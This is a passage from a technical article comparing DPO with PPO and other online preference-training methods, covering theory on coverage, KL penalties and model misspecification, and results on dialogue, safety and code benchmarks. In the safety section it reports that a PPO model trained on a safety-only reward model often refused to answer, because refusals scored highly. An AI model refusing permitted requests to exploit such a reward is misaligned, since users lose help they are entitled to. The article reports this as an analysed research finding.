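The example depends on the reference model giving $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero. Language models compute probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every response at least a tiny probability. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with $\beta = 0.1$. If a reward model scores $y_3$ 0.61 points above $y_1$, and $y_2$ far below both, RLHF also arrives at probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. The data doesn't rule out this error because the single pair contains no information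 about $y_3$, so both methods share the weakness when the reference model is realistic.

DPO can have bad solutions even when the reference model gives every response some probability. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows this under the assumptions that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Some policies that minimize the DPO loss then put nearly all their probability on unseen responses and almost none on the chosen ones. Changing $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches such a solution, but doesn't remove it.

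Training may never reach some of the solutions that the DPO loss allows. In a softmax model with one adjustable score per response, a gradient step on the DPO loss raises the score of $y_1$, lowers the score of $y_2$ by the same amount, and leaves the score of $y_3$ unchanged. Starting from the reference model, the probability of $y_3$ falls, and the policy moves slowly toward the PPO solution. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.41 by the time $y_2$ is a thousand times less likely than $y_1$.

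Real language models share weights across all responses, so training on one pair can raise the probability of unrelated text. Xu and colleagues observed this in a synthetic test with eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unseen responses too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

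### Coverage and the KL penalty

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) criticize the three-response example on different grounds in *The Importance of Online Data*. The example lets DPO's implied reward be arbitrarily wrong and assumes that people always prefer $y_1$, which would require an infinite reward gap. They instead assume that both methods learn the reward accurately on responses like those in the data, with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$, and ask what happens on other responses.

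Their answer depends on coverage, measured by the largest ratio $C$ between the probability a policy gives a response and the probability the reference model gives it. Global coverage requires a limit on this ratio for every possible policy. Local coverage requires one only for policies within a certain KL distance of the reference model. Measured on the shared goal with the true reward, the shortfalls from the best policy are at most of the order of

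$$\text{DPO: } C_{\mathrm{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{RLHF: } C_{\mathrm{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The local constant is never larger than the global one and may be much smaller. RLHF can rely on the local constant if the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$. Its optimal policy must do at least as well on the training objective as the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero. The policy's average reward can exceed the reference model's by at most $2R$, so its KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed $2R/\beta$. DPO's implied rewards, by contrast, are log-ratios that can grow indefinitely.

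The result doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, because limiting the reward model's scores without limiting the rewards that policies imply breaks the theorem's assumption that reward models and policies can express the same functions. Song and colleagues show that DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if it excluded policies beyond the same KL distance.

They prove that, without global coverage, some policy can satisfy DPO's accuracy condition and still score minus infinity on the shared goal. The proof again uses a response with zero reference probability. A softmax model gives every response some probability, so the loss becomes large instead of infinite. For example, a response of 50 tokens, each with a 1% chance under the reference model, has a probability of $10^{-100}$. Moving 10% of the policy's probability to it adds about 23 to the KL divergence, a penalty equal to 2.3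 points of reward at $\beta = 0.1$. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) also note in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output the policy in this proof.

The guarantee for RLHF can also be weak. With $R = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it allows a KL divergence of up to 100, and both of the failed PPO runs in Huang and colleagues' experiments stayed below that.

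Song and colleagues tested their explanation with a hybrid method, HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to the stored pairs and a KL penalty to fresh samples from the policy. It needs no reward model and no labels for the new samples. On Reddit summaries with Pythia-1.4B, HyPO ended at a KL divergence of 27.1, compared with 44.9 for DPO, and raised the GPT-4 win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. With Pythia-2.8B, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. These are averages over three seeds, and the smaller model's gain is less than twice the standard deviation between seeds. HyPO still fell short of published PPO results on the task, so controlling the KL divergence may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

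Moving probability to unseen responses can also help. Song and colleagues describe a model in which three responses lie along a line, so that learning about two of them affects the third. If the data shows only that the middle response beats the worst one, DPO can raise the probability of the best response, which is not in the data, while lowering the probability of the other two.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* derives a much larger advantage for online training. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, online DPO needs a number of labels proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while any offline method needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these factors are about 5 and 10,000. However, the online method receives new labels drawn from the true preferences in every round. The result therefore strongly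 supports collecting labels on fresh responses, but it doesn't apply when a fixed reward model supplies the labels.

### When the models are too limited

The equivalence theorem also fails when the reward model or the policy is not flexible enough. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work through the possible cases in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited preference data and perfect optimization. They call a reward model class misspecified if it can't express the true reward, and a policy class misspecified if it can't express the optimal policy. They measure a policy's quality by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

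| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model is misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class is misspecified | RLHF at least as good | Either can win; equal if both classes express the same rewards |

In the top right case, RLHF loses information when it fits a reward model that can't represent the preference pairs. DPO skips this step. In the bottom left case, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO instead fits the policy's log-ratios to the recorded preferences, which may not produce the policy with the highest reward.

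An example from Gopalan and colleagues illustrates the second problem. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives them equal probability, so coverage is perfect. The policy has only one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't raise the first without lowering the second. Suppose nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third. DPO correctly learns that the first is better and increases $\theta$, but this lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best. At $\beta = 2$, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.9, and more pairs in the same proportions wouldn't help. RLHF with the true reward decreases $\theta$ instead and raises the average to about 2.1.

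Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can still do worse than RLHF when only the policy class is misspecified, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective closer to the true one. But when the policy and reward classes are misspecified in the same way, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO.

Experiments are needed to determine which case applies to real models. Developers sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy, which should favor DPO. InstructGPT, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter policy. But the policy also has a harder task, because it must choose each token according to how well the response is likely to turn out, while a reward model only has to score finished responses. Shi and colleagues therefore expect the policy to be the more limited of the two when both are the same size.

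The same difference can matter when both classes are flexible enough but data is scarce. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. From $n$ pairs, a reward model can reach an error of about $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least about $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's bound is roughly 14 times the reward model's, ignoring constants. DPO can't exploit the simplicity of the reward because the best first token also depends on what is likely to follow it.

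This advantage requires a method that searches for the few relevant features, and such a search is generally impractical at scale. For a faster method, the proven error is about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and in that range the faster method's guarantee is no better than DPO's. The theorem therefore makes an advantage for reward models plausible but doesn't establish one for ordinary reward-model training.

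Shi and colleagues checked these predictions using GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, on safety preferences. When they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF a perfect reward model, RLHF beat online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but restricted the reward model, online DPO won. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, a reward model captured preferences better than DPO's log-ratios did, especially with the smaller datasets. These results match the theory, but they don't show which limitations matter in normal training, because the researchers imposed the limitations deliberately.

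### Predictions that an experiment could check

The equivalence theorem predicts that both methods will perform equally well when they use the same pairs, the same starting model and equally flexible networks. Swamy and colleagues found that online training still performed better under these conditions, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions fails in practice. The proposed explanations differ on which changes should remove the gap.

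If offline DPO falls short of online RLHF because it doesn't control its KL divergence from the reference model, adding a KL penalty on fresh, unlabeled samples should close the gap without a reward model. Offline DPO should also drift further from the reference model than online RLHF does for the same gain in quality, particularly when the preference pairs cover few kinds of response.

If the policy class is too limited, a larger policy should help DPO more than RLHF, and switching from offline to online DPO may not help much. If the reward model is the main limitation, DPO should outperform RLHF, and improving the reward model should reverse the result.

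If rewards are easier to learn than policies, a reward model should predict held-out preferences better than DPO's log-ratios when both train on the same pairs. This advantage should be largest when pairs are scarce, and the gap between the final policies should shrink as the dataset grows.

The argument from information applies only if the online method receives no new judgments. An AI judge that labels new responses, or a program that checks math answers, supplies information that the stored pairs lack. Online training should then improve more than it would with a reward model trained on those pairs, and beating DPO would not contradict the theorem.

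## Tuned PPO against DPO on dialogue, safety and code

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024), which also contains the three-response counterexample, tested whether better tuning would change the result of the early comparisons. Xu and colleagues worked out which settings PPO needs, then compared tuned PPO with DPO on two conversation datasets and two collections of programming problems. They used Llama and Code Llama models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, which were far weaker than today's models. The experiments are still informative because they include PPO's results before and after tuning, and because running code against tests measures its quality without a judge.

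### PPO before and after tuning

Most of the tuning experiments used Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all the tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The table shows pass@5, the share of problems that at least one of five generated programs solves. The last column instead shows results for Llama 2 7B trained on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses. A public reward model not used in training scored the trained model's responses.

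| Model | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 0.678 |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalization | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| + large batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| + moving-average reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

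Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, much as GRPO does within a group. If we ignore the value network, rewards of 10 and 0 give raw advantages with a standard deviation of 5 in a batch where half the programs pass and 1.4 in a batch where 2% pass. Normalization makes it 1 in both, which keeps the size of the updates steadier.

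Large batches help because correct programs are rare. If 2% of programs pass, more than a quarter of batches of 64 contain no correct program. A batch of 512, the size Xu and colleagues chose, contains about ten correct programs.

The last change updates the reference model during training by setting its weights to a moving average of the policy's weights. The reference model follows the policy with a delay, so the policy can drift far from the SFT model, and tuned PPO no longer optimizes quite the same objective as offline DPO. The policy in iterative DPO can drift in the same way, since Xu and colleagues replaced its reference model after every round.

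On introductory problems, iterative DPO scored nearly twice as high as untuned PPO but ten points lower than tuned PPO. Advantage normalization alone was enough to put PPO ahead. Tuning hardly mattered on dialogue, where untuned PPO already scored higher than iterative DPO and well above offline DPO's 0.611.

Poorly tuned PPO can also improve one measure while worsening another. On CodeContests, a harder set of competitive programming problems, the first PPO run raised the share of problems solved within 10 attempts from 0.9% to 4.3% but lowered the share solved within 1,000 attempts from 12.0% to 7.7%. The drop probably occurred because the model wrote less varied programs. The fully tuned version improved both measures, to 6.8% and 21.4%.

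### Dialogue

GPT-4 compared the final dialogue models on 100 test prompts. It judged every pair of responses in both orders, and Xu and colleagues counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. PPO won 42 comparisons against offline DPO, tied 28 and lost 30. Against iterative DPO, it won 36, tied 36 and lost 28.

These leads are small for 100 prompts. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 about one time in five. Human judges also favored PPO over offline DPO, by 45 to 29 with 26 ties, and over iterative DPO, by 38 to 33. The results don't include response lengths, so length bias could have helped either method. The dialogue results consistently favor PPO, but the gap in judged quality looks modest.

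In an appendix test that bears on the theories about the gap, the researchers trained on only the "helpful-base" part of the dataset. Offline DPO scored 0.544, barely above the SFT model, while PPO scored 0.602. Both methods scored lower with the narrower data, but PPO kept more of its gain.

They also varied $\beta$, and PPO with no KL penalty still scored 0.705, higher than DPO at any of the three values tested. This counts against the idea that PPO wins mainly because its KL penalty keeps it away from responses that nobody has judged. But a policy trained without the penalty can still stay fairly close to its starting point if training is short or the steps are small, and the appendix doesn't give the KL divergence that would show whether this one did.

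### Safety

SafeRLHF is a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues combined the labels into a single preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. The dataset's official evaluation models then measured the share of safe responses and scored helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

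After four rounds, iterative DPO with Llama 2 7B gave safe responses 99.9% of the time, and PPO 99.5%. But iterative DPO was much less helpful, with a helpfulness score of −2.96 against PPO's +1.69. With Llama 1, iterative DPO was slightly safer than PPO, at 100% against 98.6%, but again much less helpful.

The comparison with offline DPO is harder to interpret. In the main results, DPO reaches 95.8% safety with a helpfulness score of −2.86. That DPO model learned from a filtered dataset, however, while the PPO model beside it learned from the full one. The appendix makes it possible to compare them on the same pairs:

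| Preference pairs | DPO: helpfulness, safe responses | PPO: helpfulness, safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62, 71.8% | +1.69, 99.5% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | +2.46, 80.8% | +5.88, 92.6% |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86, 95.8% | −8.04, 94.9% |

PPO was safer and more helpful than DPO with the full data and with the first filter. With both filters, DPO did better on both measures. Removing the pairs in which both responses were safe left no comparisons that reward helpfulness, and the PPO model often refused to answer. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a reward model that had learned only about safety and so scored refusals highly, because a refusal is always safe. PPO did worse than DPO because it optimized this faulty reward more effectively.

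The starting model affected DPO much more than PPO. An SFT model trained on general instructions gave safe responses only 55.4% of the time after DPO. When the researchers first fine-tuned it on safe responses from SafeRLHF, that rose to 71.8%. PPO reached at least 99.5% from either starting model. In conference slides on the work, Xu and colleagues therefore advise DPO users to run another round of SFT on the accepted answers, check labels carefully, and keep generating new responses.

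### Competitive programming

The results on introductory APPS problems depended on model size:

| Code Llama model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

At each size, the methods ranked in the same order on interview and competition problems. At 7B, even carefully trained PPO did slightly worse than SFT at all three levels. Iterative DPO did worse than SFT in every comparison.

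PPO's lead over DPO was largest on CodeContests. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and the researchers used the public tests in the problem description to choose ten for the hidden tests. PPO with Code Llama 34B solved 22.4% of the test problems, SFT 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and offline DPO none. PPO also beat AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter system from 2022, which solved 16.4%. The offline DPO model had begun to write meaningless fragments. It solved nothing in 1,000 attempts per problem, although the SFT model it started from solved 15.2%, which indicates that training had broken it. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well a working DPO run would have done.

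#### What each method learned from

On APPS, PPO and iterative DPO used the same tests but trained on different samples. PPO trained for 16 epochs, generating new programs throughout and learning from their test results. For iterative DPO, the base model generated five programs per problem, and the tests sorted them into correct and incorrect. If all five failed, a correct solution from the dataset became the chosen response.

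Such substitutions were probably common. Given five attempts per problem, the 34B SFT model solved 10.1% of interview problems and 3.9% of competition problems in the test set. If the training problems were about as hard for the model that wrote the samples, roughly nine in ten interview problems would have needed a stored solution. A policy can reduce the DPO loss on those pairs by learning to favor the style of the stored code over its own, without learning what makes a program correct. The pairs were therefore much closer to offline data than one would expect from the name "iterative DPO".

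Offline DPO on CodeContests used only correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. The gap between PPO's 22.4% and DPO's zero therefore reflects differences in the loss, the source of programs and the amount of test feedback.

#### How far the researchers tuned DPO

In the appendix, Xu and colleagues report $\beta = 0.1$, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a search over batch sizes for DPO, but they don't mention a search over learning rates. On code, they trained DPO for one epoch because its performance deteriorated, and for PPO they selected the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. PPO therefore received more attention, as expected in a study designed to find PPO's best settings.

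On APPS with the 13B model, DPO's average pass@5 stayed between 12.0% and 12.6% for values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2, while PPO at its default setting reached 15.1%. The SFT model scored about 12.7% when the three difficulty levels are weighted by their number of problems, so changing $\beta$ left DPO roughly where it had started. The choice of starting model affected DPO much more. When training started from the pretrained Code Llama 13B, without SFT, DPO scored 0.24% and PPO 13.8%.

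More tuning might well have prevented DPO's collapse on CodeContests. It seems less likely to have closed the gap on APPS with the 34B model, where PPO solved almost twice as many interview-level problems as iterative DPO, unless the tuning also changed the source of the training pairs.

### Simpler online methods against PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues tested only one online reinforcement learning algorithm, so their results can't separate the merits of PPO from those of online training. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared several online algorithms. The Cohere team suspected that many of PPO's components were unnecessary for language models, because a fine-tuned model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens.

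The simplest alternative is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It treats a whole response as one action and changes the response's log-probability in proportion to the reward minus a baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues used the average of past rewards as the baseline, so they didn't need a value network.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one:

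$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

For four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, a correct response is compared with the other three's average reward of 1/3 and gets an advantage of +2/3. An incorrect one gets −2/3. GRPO without its division by the standard deviation gives +1/2 and −1/2, so the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor.

With two samples, RLOO also closely resembles online DPO, except that the size of its update depends on the difference in reward.

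The comparison also included RAFT, which samples several responses and applies ordinary supervised fine-tuning to the best. All the online methods used the same reward model for a given dataset and starting model. GPT-4 then compared their responses to 1,000 test prompts with reference responses from the datasets:

| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
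|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, four samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

DPO did much better than PPO on dialogue, but RLOO, another online method, beat both in all three columns. RLOO's lead over DPO was large on summaries but only 2.2 points on dialogue with Llama, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 prompts. RAFT, which has no reinforcement learning loss, beat DPO in every column when it had four samples to choose from, but only on summaries when it had two. These results suggest that fresh, scored responses can give an advantage over DPO without PPO, but that the number of samples matters.

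PPO's poor dialogue results reflect this PPO setup more than the algorithm. Its responses with Llama averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. A bias toward longer responses would have hurt PPO and helped DPO, so RLOO's small lead over DPO may understate the difference in quality.

Ahmadian and colleagues sampled 512 responses at a time with Pythia and 2,048 with Llama, so small batches can't explain PPO's weakness. A more likely cause is $\lambda$, which controls how PPO estimates advantages. Lower settings rely more on the value network's predictions, while $\lambda = 1$ uses the reward that the response actually received, with the value network only as a baseline. In the team's Llama dialogue runs, training reward rose steadily with $\lambda$ and was highest at 1.

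Xu and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$, so their PPO was probably closer to what Ahmadian and colleagues call vanilla policy gradient than to the PPO in the same study. Vanilla policy gradient, which uses $\lambda = 1$ without clipping, won 52.3% of Llama dialogue comparisons, while that PPO won 32.0%. Clipping made little difference, since it affected less than 5% of the loss on average and removing it did no harm. Two methods called PPO can therefore differ more in performance than PPO and DPO do.

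The experiment still favored the online methods in some ways. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and RAFT and two for PPO, but report no search for DPO. They also chose the checkpoints with the highest test reward, which favors methods that train on that reward. RLOO with four samples also generates four times as many responses per prompt as REINFORCE with one.

### Later comparisons on code

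By 2025, researchers had better code models and had largely replaced PPO with GRPO or RLOO in these comparisons. The closest follow-up to the APPS experiment comes from Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*. This team at Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to write programs that are both correct and fast. For DPO, half the pairs contrasted correct with incorrect programs and half contrasted faster with slower correct ones. The online methods earned a higher reward for faster programs, provided that they passed the tests. The percentages below are for correctness, with one attempt per problem:

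| Method | EvalPerf | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| SFT on the fastest correct programs | 79.2% | 83.2% |
| DPO, mixed pairs | 81.9% | 85.5% |
| DPO, correctness pairs only | 87.2% | 87.1% |
| GRPO | 81.4% | 87.5% |
| RLOO | 82.5% | 89.9% |

DPO improved on SFT here, unlike in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The online methods scored highest on Mercury, the harder benchmark, but DPO trained only on correctness pairs came within half a point of GRPO there and had the highest score on EvalPerf. That version of DPO had an easier task because it didn't have to learn about speed. The benchmarks are small, with 109 problems in EvalPerf and 256 in Mercury, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

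The online methods had a clearer advantage in speed on Mercury. GRPO raised the efficiency score from 74.8 to 79.2, while DPO with mixed pairs lowered it to 72.2. Feng and colleagues suggest that the original model rarely wrote fast solutions to hard problems, which left DPO few good examples to learn from. Their best overall recipe used DPO for correctness, then RLOO for speed. It scored 84.3% on EvalPerf and 90.8% on Mercury, slightly better than RLOO alone.

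Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) report a larger apparent gap in *Afterburner*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B to improve a program repeatedly, using measurements of the program's speed and memory use. After four rounds of improvement, the SFT model solved 48.3% of problems, DPO 51.7% and GRPO 57.0%. SFT and DPO soon stopped improving, while GRPO reached 61.7% by the tenth round. But DPO started from the SFT model and learned from stored human programs, whereas GRPO started from a model fine-tuned on about 2,000 Gemini 2.5 Pro responses that included reasoning. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the training method from the help of a much stronger model.

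Other teams have found that DPO can fail to improve on SFT for code. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), SFT beat DPO on most measures of correctness, and DPO made DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B less accurate than it was before training. *PreciseCoder* (2026) trained a code-repair component with DPO, once on pairs from the model itself and once on pairs built from DeepSeek outputs, and neither version improved on SFT.

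Repeated DPO has worked on database queries, however. In *ExCoT* (2025), a model first learned from pairs of GPT-4o outputs. It then wrote its own queries, ran them on a database to see which were correct, and trained on the resulting pairs. Accuracy rose steadily over several rounds, which makes it doubtful that iterative DPO is inherently unsuited to code. Using the model's own programs on both sides of a pair may partly explain this success, and Feng and colleagues also used programs sampled from their model. It can't be the full explanation, because *PreciseCoder*'s pairs also came from the model itself and brought no gain.

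In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) found a collapse much like that of offline DPO on CodeContests. They used an RLOO-style loss, not DPO, to train models on 8,321 stored programs for 609 problems, with no new sampling. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's score on MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python problems, rose from 64% to 79% after one pass over the data and fell to zero after ten. Five of the six models they tested ended well below their peak.

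Usually, the model moved away from the incorrect programs faster than from the correct ones, and then its performance broke down. Training on a stored dataset keeps penalizing the same failures long after the model has stopped producing them. Anand and colleagues' result suggests that an earlier DPO checkpoint on CodeContests might have scored above zero. The learning rate is a less convincing explanation for the zero score, because Xu and colleagues used $10^{-6}$, which is in a range where Anand and colleagues' models barely changed, though the two losses may behave differently.

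Training on stored programs doesn't always help, even before a collapse. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an earlier study from the same group, found that offline training did not improve MBPP results for a 7B model that already did well. The researchers suggested that a little online training might be needed.

Online training on code may not require fresh samples at every step either. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) presents OAPL, a reinforcement learning method that can train on samples from a much older version of the policy. DeepCoder's developers had trained it from a 14B reasoning model with a variant of GRPO. OAPL started from the same model and generated the programs it trained on in two offline stages. It matched DeepCoder's accuracy on the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark with about 200,000 samples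 instead of 650,000. The proportional saving in total compute was somewhat smaller, because DeepCoder's early samples were limited to half the later maximum length.

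## How much depends on data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

Training a general assistant with DPO requires choosing preference data, and PPO also requires a reward model and training prompts. In 2024 Ivison and colleagues measured how much the algorithm and each of these choices matter. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, an Allen Institute for AI model built on Llama 2, and varied one choice at a time. They tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The overall score is the average of the six category scores, so a category with one benchmark counts as much as a category with three.

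### Preference data

The researchers first ran DPO on 14 sets of preference pairs, including two versions of a dataset called UltraFeedback. The labels came from paid annotators, volunteers, votes on web forums or other language models. These are some of the results:

| Training data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
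| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| SHP-2 (web votes) | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, single rating | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

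The best and worst datasets are 9.5 points apart. Size explains little of this gap, since HelpSteer has a seventeenth as many pairs as HH-RLHF and did about as well. UltraFeedback worked best when its labels came from the average of separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, rather than from one overall rating.

Much of the difference in average score between datasets comes from single categories. Training on Chatbot Arena's 2024 data lowered the safety score by 33.7 points, which alone would lower the overall average by 5.6 points, slightly more than it actually fell. Ivison and colleagues infer that Chatbot Arena's volunteer voters generally prefer more toxic answers. Half of UltraFeedback's 4.2-point gain came from truthfulness, which only one benchmark, TruthfulQA, measures. Factuality stayed within about a point of the SFT model's score with every dataset.

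In tests on subsets of UltraFeedback, the quality of the judgments mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote the responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) instead emphasizes the quality of the chosen responses and finds that the rejected ones matter less. The two findings are partly compatible, because better judgments also put better responses on the chosen side.

### DPO and PPO on the same labels

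To compare algorithms, the researchers took five datasets and cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's:

| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
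| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.7 |

PPO did better than DPO overall on all five datasets, but always by a small margin. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win on all five by chance about one time in 16.

Some of the averages in the bottom row hold across datasets better than others. Coding is the most consistent, with PPO ahead on all five datasets. Part of that lead arises because DPO pushed coding below the SFT model's 45.1 on three datasets, and as low as 39.0 on Nectar, while PPO stayed above 45.1 on all of them. PPO's safety advantage comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO's score fell to 67.3 and PPO's to 79.4. On the other four datasets, PPO scored 0.2 points lower on safety on average. Most of the reasoning gain and most of the loss in truthfulness come from Nectar.

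On Nectar, DPO raised truthfulness by 11.5 points over the SFT model and lowered coding by 6.1. PPO raised truthfulness by 3.5 points and coding by 0.5. These changes may be smaller because PPO's policy stayed closer to its starting point, but that explanation is incomplete at best, since PPO changed reasoning more than DPO did on the same data.

Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to write out their reasoning when given a reasoning or math problem, even when the prompt contained no example of doing so. They suggest this may explain PPO's gains in reasoning.

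PPO's instruction-following average was only 0.1 points higher than DPO's, but the results differed by benchmark. PPO tended to do better on both versions of AlpacaEval, with an average lead of 3.4 points on the second. It must therefore have done worse on the remaining benchmark, IFEval, which uses a program instead of a judge to check whether a response follows explicit instructions.

### The reward model

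Next, the researchers tried to improve PPO's reward model by increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters and, separately, by training it on a mixture of six datasets instead of UltraFeedback alone. All the policies in the table still had 13 billion parameters and trained on UltraFeedback's prompts. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. For the best-of-16 test, the SFT model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one.

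| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain over SFT | GSM8K after PPO | Overall after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback was much better at picking answers, but using it in PPO raised the average score by only 0.6 points. About 0.4 of those points came from a five-point gain on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that is one of two benchmarks in one of the six categories. The KL penalty was also retuned for the larger reward model, so its size may not explain the whole gain. The 13B mixture model had the best RewardBench score of the four reward models but produced the worst policy.

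Part of the contrast between 10.3 and 0.6 comes from the choice of tests. The best-of-16 average covers only benchmarks that require long answers, while the overall score includes others, such as factuality, that preference training barely changes. The two procedures also use the reward model differently. Best-of-16 uses it to score the SFT model's answers to the test question itself, whereas PPO uses it to score a changing policy's answers to training prompts, and the policy then answers new questions without the reward model.

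A reward model can also rank responses well and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, meaning that the scores differ little across the responses the policy is likely to write. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give three responses to a prompt. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Both rank the responses the same way, so best-of-$N$ would pick the same answer with either. But PPO learns from the size of the differences between scores, and the first model's variance is 2,500 times smaller.

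Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

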